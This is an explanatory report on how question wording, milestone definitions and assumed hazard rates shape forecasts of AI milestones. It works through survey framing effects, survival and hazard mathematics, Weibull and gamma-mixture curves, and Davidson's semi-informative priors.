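# How deadlines, wording and assumed hazard rates shape forecasts of AI milestones

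## What a forecast with a date in it says

AI timeline forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every kind of work better and more cheaply than people. They matter to policy because decisions to speed up or regulate a technology rest on a guess about how fast it will develop. The estimates depend on what forecasters believe about AI and also, sometimes heavily, on how the question is asked.

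The wording of a question can heavily affect the date people forecast. In an October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) randomly split a large group of AI researchers in half and asked each half about the same achievement in a different but logically equivalent way. The median date was 17 years away for one half and 34 years away for the other.

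Much of the evidence on this problem comes from two expert panels and a website. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire for researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. Its lead researcher ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, gathers regular forecasts from more than 330 experts and from 60 "superforecasters", people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Metaculus is a public forecasting site where anyone can enter a probability or a distribution over dates, and it scores the entries once the outcome is known.

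### One curve behind two questions

A milestone is a stated AI achievement whose arrival someone is forecasting. A deadline question gives a date and asks how likely the milestone is by then, such as the chance by 2040. A date question asks when the milestone will arrive. More careful date questions give a probability and ask for a year, such as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. ESPAI uses both deadline questions, which it calls "fixed-years framing", and date questions that give a probability, which it calls "fixed-probabilities framing".

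Both kinds of question can be answered from the same probability curve, which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date (the cumulative distribution function). For a deadline question, the forecaster starts with a date and finds the probability, while for a date question they start with a probability and find the date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, previously gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's forecast answers a deadline question, by giving a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, and a date question, by giving the end of 2028 as the date when the chance reaches 50%.

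This is why Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, called the two framings logically equivalent. They added that a questionnaire has room for only a few questions, so the two framings will pick out different points on the curve. The points from both framings should still lie on the same curve.

The curve can never fall, since a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 196 participants nonetheless gave lower probabilities for later dates, and that the team removed those answers as errors.

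A date question presumes that the chance will reach the stated level some day, so the equivalence holds only if respondents who doubt this can answer "never". Some ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public when AI might have experiences of its own, but its date questions had no "never" option. The paper warns that this may have made the dates earlier. The median researcher who answered its deadline questions gave a 70% chance by 2100, leaving 30% for later dates and "never" combined.

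### Survival probability and hazard rate

The probability curve gives the total chance of a breakthrough between now and a given date. Forecasters often consider shorter periods, asking how likely a breakthrough is this year if none has come yet. Two further quantities connect these short-term probabilities to the total.

Suppose someone throws a die once a year, and a milestone arrives the first time it comes up six. The survival probability is the chance that the milestone has not arrived by a given date. After one throw it is 5/6, or 83%. After two it is 5/6 times 5/6, or 69%, after four it is 48% and after ten it is 16%. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. For the die it is one in six every year, however long the wait has been.

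The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then. It is easy to confuse with the chance, seen from today, that the milestone arrives in that year. If a die is thrown once a year, the hazard rate for the first six is one in six every year. But the chance today that the first six comes up in year ten is only about 3%, because an earlier throw will probably have produced one already.

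A forecaster who accepts this die as a model can answer either kind of question from the same curve. The chance by a given year is one minus the survival probability, which gives 52% by year four and 84% by year ten. That chance first reaches 50% in year four and 90% in year thirteen.

AI milestones do not wait for an annual throw, so the general formula treats time as continuous. Cut the future into very short steps. If the hazard rate during one step is h and the step lasts d years, the chance of getting through it without the milestone is about 1 − h × d, which for a tiny step is almost exactly exp(−h × d), where exp is the exponential function. Getting through all the steps means multiplying these chances together, and multiplying exponentials adds up what is inside them. Write H(t) for the hazard added up from now to time t. The survival probability is then exp(−H(t)), and the chance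 that the milestone has arrived by time t is

1 − exp(−H(t)).

The die fits this formula with a constant hazard of about 0.182 per year. That is slightly more than one sixth because the hazard applies continuously, while the chance that the milestone is still to come shrinks during the year. Over ten years the hazard adds up to 1.82, and 1 − exp(−1.82) gives the same 84%.

The formula also converts a probability of arrival into an accumulated hazard. A 10% chance corresponds to a hazard of 0.105, a 50% chance to 0.693, and a 90% chance to 2.303. So "even odds by 2040" means that the hazard between now and 2040 adds up to 0.693. That total could be spread evenly over the years or fall almost entirely in 2039.

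### What a median year leaves out

A median year is the date at which the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 50%, and very different curves can share the same median. For example, the wait for a six on a die rolled once a year has a median of about four years, and so does a building project that is equally likely to finish at any moment between three and five years from now. The chance of arrival within two years is 31% for the die and zero for the project. After ten years the project has certainly finished, but there is still a 16% chance that the die has never shown a six.

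The phrase "the expected year" is ambiguous. For the die, the single most likely year is the first, the median is the fourth, and the average waiting time is six years. A forecaster asked "when do you expect it?" could reasonably give any of these answers.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the LEAP panel answered both a deadline question and a date question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Institute's headline was "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but that figure applies only within the 80% of cases in which AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying each chance by 0.8 gives the overall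 chance by that date, which is about 40% for 2050.

| By | Chance of arrival | Survival probability | Average hazard rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 80% | 1.7% a year (counted from 2026) |
| 2050 | 40% | 60% | 2.6% a year |
| 2065 | 60% | 40% | 2.7% a year |
| 2100 | 80% | 20% | 2.0% a year |

On these numbers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. The calculation treats a panel's median answers as if one person had given them, which is only roughly legitimate, but the gap between "50% by 2050" and "40% by 2050" comes from dropping the condition, not from this approximation. The last column shows that this composite expert thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in any one year around 2050, if it hasn't come by then, than in any one year of the next decade. A median year can't convey this.

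Some researchers have argued for publishing more of the curve. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents the ESPAI results as a range. It suggests that a writer who needs a single sentence should report, instead of one median year, that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues that people should spread their own estimates over a broad range of years. Well-informed people have long disagreed about AI dates, and about half the time the other side turns out to see more clearly, so a narrow range requires more confidence in one's own view than that record justifies. Many of the experts also hold broad distributions themselves. A reader could reject Ord's argument because some experts have better evidence than others, and still accept that a forecaster with a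 broad curve misleads people by publishing only its midpoint.

### Three choices that move the date

A questioner can give respondents years and ask for probabilities (a deadline question), or give them probabilities and ask for years (a date question). The 17-year and 34-year answers came from changing only this choice for the same milestone.

The questioner also decides what event counts. ESPAI's central milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used the same name for a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. That milestone is much easier to reach, so, as Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017, it should produce earlier dates, other things equal. Such a difference does not make the forecasts inconsistent.

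Definitions can also differ in less visible ways. The LEAP question about AGI concerns the panel's future opinion, so respondents have to guess what their colleagues will come to agree on as well as what AI will be able to do. A summary can easily omit this detail. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found an error in the handling of a question that worked this way, and the Institute revised both the post and the report behind it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave two forecasts that look alike: a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and there was a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both deadlines are the end of 2027, so the forecasts differ because they concern different milestones.

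The remaining choice is how the hazard rate changes over time. To get the chance by 2030 from a 50% chance by 2040, a forecaster has to assume that the hazard rate stays constant, like the die's, or that it rises or falls. Forecasters who build models state this assumption openly, while analysts who fit a smooth curve through three survey answers usually say less about theirs.

### A framing effect is not yet a bias

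A framing effect occurs when a change in wording changes people's answers even though the event they are asked about is the same. People often overlook the second condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an overview of the field, lists as a framing effect the gap of more than 69 years between researchers' dates for HLMI and their dates for "full automation of labor", in which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It also gives HLMI Müller and Bostrom's easier-to-meet definition, not the one ESPAI respondents answered about. Grace and colleagues, whose survey produced the gap, call it a framing effect only insofar as the two phrases refer to the same event, and say they do not know what accounts for it.

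The gap between 17 and 34 years is easier to interpret. Both halves of the sample read the same definition of the milestone and were assigned a framing at random, so they should have held much the same beliefs. The chance of HLMI cannot have been 50% by both 2040 and 2057 unless HLMI had no chance of arriving in between, which hardly anyone believes. At least one set of answers therefore misstated the chances.

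ESPAI respondents who were given fixed years forecast later dates than the other respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this doesn't show that the later dates were wrong. A bias is an error that leans consistently in one direction, and that direction has to be measured against what happens. HLMI might arrive before the earlier date or after the later one, in which case both groups erred in the same direction. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, and in the 2024 preprint they still did not know. They gave the two framings equal weight, which is reasonable given that uncertainty, though the average is right only if the two errors happen to cancel. They also counted the framing effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general, and the gap alone supports no stronger conclusion.

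Outcomes can settle whether forecasts lean early or late, but a single outcome rarely does. If HLMI arrives 30 years after the survey, that does not refute a forecaster who gave it even odds of arriving by year 17, because milestones given even odds should miss their dates half the time. The test needs many milestones. If forecasters give each of twenty milestones even odds of arriving by its own date, about ten should arrive in time, and if seventeen do, the forecasts leaned late. But one advance in general ability can bring several AI milestones at once, so twenty milestones may provide far fewer than twenty independent checks.

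## How one probability implies different dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a milestone arrives within five years. Toby Ord put roughly that chance on transformative AI in the essay for Forethought. Someone planning a one-year project or a fifteen-year career needs other numbers, such as the chance by next year or the year by which arrival is more likely than not. The 20% determines only the accumulated hazard over the five years, −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.223 (ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp). The other numbers depend on how the hazard changes over time.

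### Three curves through the same point

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, which gives the waiting time an exponential distribution. Spreading 0.223 evenly over five years makes the hazard 0.0446 per year, so the chance of arrival by year t is 1 − exp(−0.0446 × t). That is 4.4% within one year and 49% within 15. Multiplying survival probabilities, as with the die, also gives the second figure, because the chance of no arrival in three five-year periods is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

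To let the hazard rise or fall, forecasters can use the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. In the standard form, which the US standards agency NIST gives in its statistics handbook, the accumulated hazard is time raised to a power. Call that power k, the shape. Rescaling the curve so that it passes through 20% at year five gives these formulas:

accumulated hazard: H(t) = 0.223 × (t/5)^k

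hazard rate: h(t) = 0.0446 × k × (t/5)^(k − 1)

chance of arrival by year t: 1 − 0.8^((t/5)^k)

With k = 1, the hazard is constant, as before. With k = 2, it grows in proportion to time, from zero today to 8.9% a year at year five and 27% a year at year 15. With k = 0.5, it shrinks from 5% a year at year one to 2.2% at year five and 1.3% at year 15.

| Hazard | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 90% after |
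|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 9.5% | 20% | 32% | 48 years | 532 years |
| Constant (k = 1) | 4.4% | 20% | 49% | 15.5 years | 52 years |
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.9% | 20% | 87% | 8.8 years | 16 years |

Three forecasters using these three curves would give the same probability of arrival within five years, but their medians would span almost 40 years. The falling hazard gives the highest chance of arrival by any date before year five and the lowest by any date after it.

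A single median date likewise implies different near-term probabilities. A median of 15.5 years, as in the middle row, implies a 20% chance within five years under a constant hazard, 7% under the rising curve and 33% under the falling curve. So a forecaster who assumes a rising hazard will have the earliest median among those who agree on a 20% chance within five years, but the lowest five-year probability among those who agree on the median.

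### When time passes and nothing happens

If two years pass without the milestone or any other relevant news, three years remain before the original deadline. The updated chance of reaching the milestone by then depends only on the hazard in those three years. It equals one minus the ratio of the survival probability at year five to the survival probability at year two.

If two years pass without the milestone, a constant hazard leaves three-fifths of the original cumulative hazard of 0.223, and the forecast should drop from 20% to 12.5%. Under the rising curve, only 16% of the total hazard fell in those two years, so the forecast drops to 17%. Under the falling curve, 63% did, so the forecast should drop to 8%.

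A forecaster can rationally think that their forecast will probably fall, because it might instead jump. Under the constant hazard, there is an 8.5% chance that the milestone arrives in the first two years, which takes the forecast to 100%, and a 91.5% chance that it does not, which takes the forecast to 12.5%. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 20%, the same as the original forecast.

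As time passes without the milestone being reached, a forecast for a fixed date changes differently from one for a fixed length of time. After two years, the forecaster with a constant hazard still gives 20% for the next five years and a median 15.5 years away. The forecaster with the rising curve now gives 33% for the next five years, and the one with the falling curve gives 12%. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard may therefore be consistent in saying "about fifteen years away" for a decade.

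*Decay Functions*, a post about building an automated forecasting bot, sorts questions into the same three patterns and uses a shortcut for the constant one: once a quarter of the time has passed, the probability has fallen by about a quarter. In the running example the shortcut gives 12%, close to the correct 12.5%. It fails for likely events. If something has a 90% chance of happening within a year and has not happened after six months, the shortcut gives 45%, but the correct figure is 68%. The shortcut omits the division by the survival probability, and this omission matters little only when that probability is near one.

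The post's examples show how much the pattern can matter. In a negotiation over the US debt ceiling, both sides gain by holding out, so perhaps a tenth of the chance of a deal falls in the first eleven months of the year. A 70% forecast made in January should therefore still be about 68% at the start of December if there is no deal yet. A ceasefire is most fragile in its first weeks. The post suggests that a 40% chance of collapse within a year should fall to 10% or less after six quiet months, which corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter of about one-third.

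### Why the hazard might rise

The hazard can rise because people put more effort into the search each year. If every unit of research effort has the same small chance of producing the milestone, the hazard is proportional to that year's effort, so it doubles every year if effort does. Fitting this to the running example gives a 0.7% chance in the first year, 20% by the end of the fifth, 50% after 6.6 years and 90% after 8.3.

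Such a curve climbs from 10% to 90% in less than four and a half years, and few AI forecasters are that sure of the date. They may doubt that effort will keep doubling, or that each unit of effort has the same chance of success.

The second doubt is important because exponential growth in computing power does not always imply a rising hazard. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a model by Tom Davidson, one version of which treats every 1% increase in the computing power of the largest AI system as one trial with a fixed chance of success. If computing power grows fourfold every year, there are about 139 such trials each year, so the hazard stays constant. If each extra unit of computing power had a fixed chance of success instead, the hazard would rise exponentially. Anyone who argues from growing inputs to a rising hazard needs to say which assumption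 they are making. The percentage version is easier to justify when each advance is harder to find than the last.

Growth can also slow. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that the computing power used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year. It argues that investment in computing and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI can sustain its own progress by about then or progress slows. Under the 1% rule, a slowdown from fourfold to twofold growth would halve the hazard. The argument therefore supports a high hazard for a few years and a lower one afterwards if AGI has not arrived. None of the three curves in the table has this shape.

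A hazard can also rise because a milestone has prerequisites. Suppose it requires two separate inventions, each with a constant hazard of about 12% a year. The chance that both exist by year t is (1 − exp(−0.119 × t))², which is again 20% at year five. It is only 1.2% at year one, because both inventions would have to arrive within that year, and 69% at year 15. The hazard of the pair starts at zero and reaches 7% a year by year five and 11% by year 15. It levels off below 12%, because once one invention exists, only the hazard of the other remains. The hazard of the rising Weibull, by contrast, increases without limit.

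### Why not knowing the difficulty makes it fall

Suppose the true hazard is constant but the forecaster doesn't know what it is. The milestone may be easy, with a hazard of 0.20 per year, or hard, with a hazard of 0.01 per year, and the forecaster considers the two equally likely. The average hazard is then 0.105 per year.

Then ten years pass without the milestone. The chance of this was exp(−2), or 13.5%, if the milestone is easy, and exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, if it is hard. The odds of easy against hard are now 13.5 to 90.5, so the forecaster should put 13% on easy. The forecaster's average hazard falls from 10.5% a year to 0.13 × 0.20 + 0.87 × 0.01, or about 3.5%, although the true rate never changed. (If the 20% and 1% are chances per calendar year instead of continuous rates, the result is 3.0%.) With more years without the milestone, the forecaster's hazard falls towards 1%.

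Statisticians know this effect from populations whose members differ. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *On mixture failure rate ordering*, describe it with the phrase "weakest populations are dying first". In a batch of machine parts, for example, the bad ones break early, so the batch seems to become more reliable. For an AI milestone, the mixture consists of possibilities the forecaster considers, and each year without the milestone removes some of the weight from those in which it was easy. The falling hazard reflects the forecaster's knowledge and does not mean that researchers are getting further from success.

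Two possible rates are too few for most real cases. A common choice is to spread belief over all positive rates with a gamma distribution, in which the weight on a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ). The average rate is a/b, and a small a means great uncertainty. The survival probability is the average of exp(−λt) over these weights, an integral that Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, worked out for estimating how often rare events happen. The result is the gamma-mixture formula:

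survival probability: S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

hazard rate: h(t) = a / (b + t)

The hazard starts at a/b and then falls. Each year without the event adds one to b and leaves a unchanged, so b acts like a count of earlier years in which nothing happened. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, an essay on how long a web service is likely to last, points out this equivalence for the case a = 1. In that case the survival probability is 1/(1 + t/b), which economists and psychologists call a hyperbolic curve. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses the same curve to describe how someone should value a future reward when the risk of losing it is unknown.

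With a = 1 and b = 20, the formula fits the running example, and the chance of arrival by year t is t/(20 + t). That is 4.8% within one year, 20% within five, 43% within 15 and 50% within 20. The hazard falls from 5% a year today to 4% in year five and 2.9% in year 15. If the milestone has not arrived after two years, the forecast for the original five-year deadline should be 12%. The median arrival date is 20 years away today, but after ten years without arrival it will be 30 years away.

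These figures are fairly close to those for the constant hazard, which gives 49% within 15 years and 12.5% after two years without the milestone. Moderate doubt about the rate changes little in the first decade or so. Much wider doubt has a larger effect. With a = 1/4, the chances become 6.1% within one year and 34% within 15, which is closer to the falling Weibull curve. The gamma mixture starts from a finite rate, whereas the Weibull hazard is infinite at time zero.

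A gamma distribution is mostly a convenient choice, but it has some justification. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* reports that a risk with a gamma distribution across a population keeps one among the survivors. For many models, the risk among survivors approaches a gamma distribution even if it starts out with a different one. So a forecaster's initial choice of distribution should matter less as more years pass without the milestone.

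*Decay Functions* calls a constant hazard the most conservative default for a question with no clear pattern. This default avoids any claim that the hazard changes, but it assumes that the forecaster knows the rate exactly and so would learn nothing from even fifty years of failure about how hard the milestone is. That is a strong assumption for a machine that nobody has built, though it may be nearly true for an earthquake zone with a long record.

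The two forces can also act together. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, showed that a mixture of constant or falling hazards always has a falling hazard, and that a mixture of rising hazards may also have a falling one. In one example, 70% of the parts have a rising Weibull hazard with shape 1.5 and the other 30% have a low constant hazard. The mixture's hazard begins to fall while half of the parts with a rising hazard still work, because the constant-hazard parts make up a growing share of those left.

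A forecaster might assume that the hazard grows in proportion to time, as in the Weibull curve with k = 2, but at an unknown rate that follows a gamma distribution with a = 1. Fitted to the running example, the survival probability is 100/(100 + t²). The chance of arrival is 1% within one year, 20% within five and 69% within 15. The hazard rises to 10% a year at year ten, then declines to 8% at year 20 and 6% at year 30. After two years without the milestone, the forecast for the original deadline should be 17%, the same as under the plain rising curve, because the forecaster has learned hardly anything about the difficulty. For an AI milestone, where inputs are growing and nobody knows how much will be enough, a hazard that rises and later falls seems easier to defend than any of the three curves in the table.

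### Fast progress and rising hazard

The speed of AI progress is how far systems advance in a year. The hazard also depends on where the milestone lies and how much the forecaster knows about its location, so rapid progress is not the same as a rising hazard, though people often treat it that way.

80,000 Hours reports that the length of coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete was doubling every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how many more doublings a milestone needs, and gives each one the same 1.5% chance of being enough. Doubling every four months means 15 doublings in five years and a 20% chance of arrival, while doubling every seven months means between eight and nine doublings and a 12% chance. The hazard is constant in both cases, at about 4.5% a year in the first and 2.6% in the second. The change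 of pace raised the hazard once, and it will not rise again unless the pace quickens further.

The forecaster might instead be sure that the milestone needs at most 75 more doublings, and think every number up to 75 equally likely. At the four-month pace, the chance within five years is again 20%, but the chance within 15 years is 60% instead of 49%, and arrival is certain by year 25. The pace of progress is the same as before, but the hazard now rises because each year without the milestone brings progress closer to the assumed maximum.

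The hazard can also rise steeply when progress is slow. A crew that digs a tunnel at one metre a day through a mountain of known width has almost no chance of breaking through in the first years and is nearly certain to do so in the last month. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord lists among common mistakes extending trends that have no clear finish line and assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Forecasters who make the first mistake will tend to assume a hazard that rises too steeply, and those who make the second will miss the point at which it might drop.

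### Recovering the hazard from several deadlines

A forecaster who gives probabilities for several deadlines reveals part of the curve. Each probability P corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln(1 − P). The average yearly hazard between two deadlines is the increase in accumulated hazard divided by the number of years between them. The same calculation works on dates given for fixed probabilities, and this report later uses it to find the hazards implied by AI researchers' survey answers.

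Ord's published curve for transformative AI has a median of 2038, 12 years after the forecast. Its 80% interval runs from three years to 100, with 10% of the probability before year three and 10% after year 100. Together with the one-in-five chance within five years, these figures give four points on the curve.

| Years from the forecast | Chance by the end | Accumulated hazard | Average hazard in the period |
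|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10% | 0.105 | 3.5% a year |
| 3 to 5 | 20% | 0.223 | 5.9% a year |
| 5 to 12 | 50% | 0.693 | 6.7% a year |
| 12 to 100 | 90% | 2.303 | 1.8% a year |

The hazard rises for about a decade and then falls a long way, which no single Weibull curve can do. The shape of a Weibull curve through two points is ln(H₂/H₁) divided by ln(t₂/t₁), where H₁ and H₂ are the accumulated hazards at times t₁ and t₂. Ord's points give a shape of about 1.4 between years three and 12, which means a rising hazard, and about 0.6 between years 12 and 100, which means a falling one. A single Weibull curve fitted to all four points would misrepresent both the rise and the fall.

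Ord also divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. The 13% can mislead because it is an unconditional chance. There is a 37% chance that such AI will not have arrived before the third term, and if it has not, the chance of arrival during that term is 13/37, or 35%. The hazard rates for the three terms are about 12%, 17% and 11% a year, so on Kokotajlo's numbers a president who takes office in 2033 without such AI would face about the same yearly chance of its arrival as the current president does.

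Recovered hazards also show whether a set of answers is coherent. Probabilities that are lower for later dates, like those Grace and colleagues discarded, imply a negative hazard. A median can also contradict a deadline probability, because nobody can consistently give a 20% chance within five years and a median of four years. Answers whose probabilities never fall over time are coherent, even if the implied hazard is strange. A forecaster who gives 20% by year five, 21% by year six and 50% by year seven implies a hazard of 1.3% a year followed by one of 46%. That jump would be odd for a scientific discovery but sensible for a product with an announced launch date.

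Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance within five years, and two years later still gives it 20% for the same deadline. The two forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, since news may have arrived in between, but the implied hazard has risen. If each forecast assumes a constant hazard, it has gone from 4.5% to 7.4% a year, an increase of two-thirds, and the forecaster should be able to name the news that caused it. Forecasters often become more optimistic about a technology by accident because they leave an old probability unchanged.

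People round their probabilities, which can distort the hazard rates calculated from them. If Ord's chance of arrival within three years had been 12% instead of 10%, the hazard would have been 4.3% a year for the first three years and 4.8% for the next two, and most of the early rise would have disappeared. The fall after year 12 is much less sensitive to such changes. Even if the chance of arrival within 100 years were 99% instead of 90%, the average hazard after year 12 would be only 4.4% a year, still well below the 6.7% of the years before.

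## Models that count years without success

The gamma mixture needs a starting rate, but a machine that does not exist has no past successes from which to estimate one. One family of models uses only two facts that nearly everyone accepts: how long people have been trying, and that they have not yet succeeded.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, after n trials with s successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the record, which statisticians call virtual observations.

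*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts by applying this rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Most people date the field to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of no AGI through the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

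Oddly, the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever length of time counts as a trial, and the chance of a success within the first m trials is m/(m + 1). In 1956, a forecaster counting in years would have given AGI a 91% chance within a decade. Counting in two-year periods would have given 83%, and counting in months 99%. The time unit matters much less after many years without success. In 2020, counting in either years or months would have given AGI about a 20% chance by 2036.

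The forecast still depends on the start date. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is roughly m/(n + m). If the count starts in 2000, about when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, the chance by 2036 is 43%. If it starts in 1800, the chance is 7%. The rule implies that anything that has lasted Y years has even odds of lasting another Y. Davidson's counterexample is a new building that has stood for a month. The rule gives it even odds of coming down within another month, but nobody expects that, because people know that buildings usually last for years.

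### Davidson's prior

Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability that reflects how hard such projects usually are. Call it 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

where v is the number of virtual successes. A large v means that the forecaster is confident about the difficulty and learns little from failure. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1. The resulting distribution over the trial that first succeeds is called beta-geometric. It is the step-by-step counterpart of the gamma mixture, with a = v and b = v × N, and its hazard per trial falls for the same reason.

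To choose N, Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, but that list leaves out failures, so he gave both a cautious estimate of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he thought least relevant, are solved at about 1/170 a year. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested a ceiling of 1/130. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

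With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI was 1/300 in 1957 and, after 64 failures, 1/364 in 2021. The chance of no AGI through the end of 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%. So the chance of AGI is 4.2%, the figure in Davidson's own table. (Epoch AI's summary gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but that is the chance by 2036.)

For any other first-trial probability 1/N, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(N + 79). A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 12%, 1/100 gives 8.9%, 1/1000 gives 1.5% and 1/3000 gives 0.5%. The 64 failures have little effect in the middle of this range, where they lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Davidson concluded that the long failure to build AGI is not a strong reason to think it is far off. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% must have thought from the outset that AGI would take hundreds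 or thousands of years.

A commenter on Epoch AI's post called the first-trial probability "useless" because AI research never had a clear-cut first trial. The historical point is fair, but it affects the arithmetic less. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts at 1/300 and sees 64 failures holds exactly the same beliefs as one who starts at 1/364 in 2021. The important judgment is that one more year of research had about a 1-in-364 chance of success, and a sceptic can dispute that number directly.

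### What counts as a trial

Counting in calendar years assumes that a year of research in 1960 was worth as much as a year in 2020. The field grew enormously in between, so Davidson also counted trials in units of researchers' work and computing power. The choice of unit determines how the hazard rate changes over time.

If each trial is a researcher-year, meaning one year of work by one person, and the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, the hazard climbs for decades. It levels off at about 10% a year once the evidence of past failures offsets the growth. The table compares this with using calendar years as trials. Both rows use one virtual success and give AGI a 25% chance within the first century of research, which is what a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year implies.

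| Unit of trial | Hazard in 2020 | Hazard in 2056 | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2056 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 0.27% a year | 0.25% a year | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| One researcher-year | 0.08% a year | 2.6% a year | 3% | 24% | 97% |

The chances are conditional on no AGI by the end of 2020. The two units give nearly the same chance for 2036 but very different chances for 2100. The second row also depends on growth in the number of researchers continuing until 2100, which would mean more than 4,000 times as many as in 2020.

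Davidson rejected this unit. It concentrates the probability in a few decades, which he thought too confident for someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is, and even a thousand years of failure would not lower a forecaster's probability of success in the next year. He preferred to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far as one trial. The argument for this uses an economic model in which research progress depends on the number of researchers and what they already know. If past knowledge speeds up new work less than proportionally, the level of technology is proportional to total researcher-years raised to some power, so each 1% of extra effort improves the technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumed that equal percentage improvements have equal chances of producing AGI.

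The forecast depends mostly on that assumption, which suits a forecaster who cannot estimate the effort AGI needs to within several factors of ten. Someone who could estimate it to within a single factor of ten would have reason to accept a rising hazard rate.

Under steady growth, Davidson's preferred unit gives a slowly falling hazard, as calendar years do, but at a different level. He assumed 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which gives AI roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%.

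For computing power, Davidson used the 1% rule described earlier. By his figures, the computing power of the largest AI system grew tenfold about every 3.6 years between 1956 and 2020. He assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and tried two budgets for the largest system. A budget of $100 million means a tenfold increase every 4.8 years, and $100 billion means one every 2.5 years. In his central case, the chance by 2036 is 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger. The average hazard is about 0.45% a year with the smaller budget and 0.87% with the larger, so assuming the larger budget nearly doubles it. Growth has since been faster than either budget implied. 80,000 Hours reports a more than fourfold increase each year, which is a tenfold increase in under 20 months.

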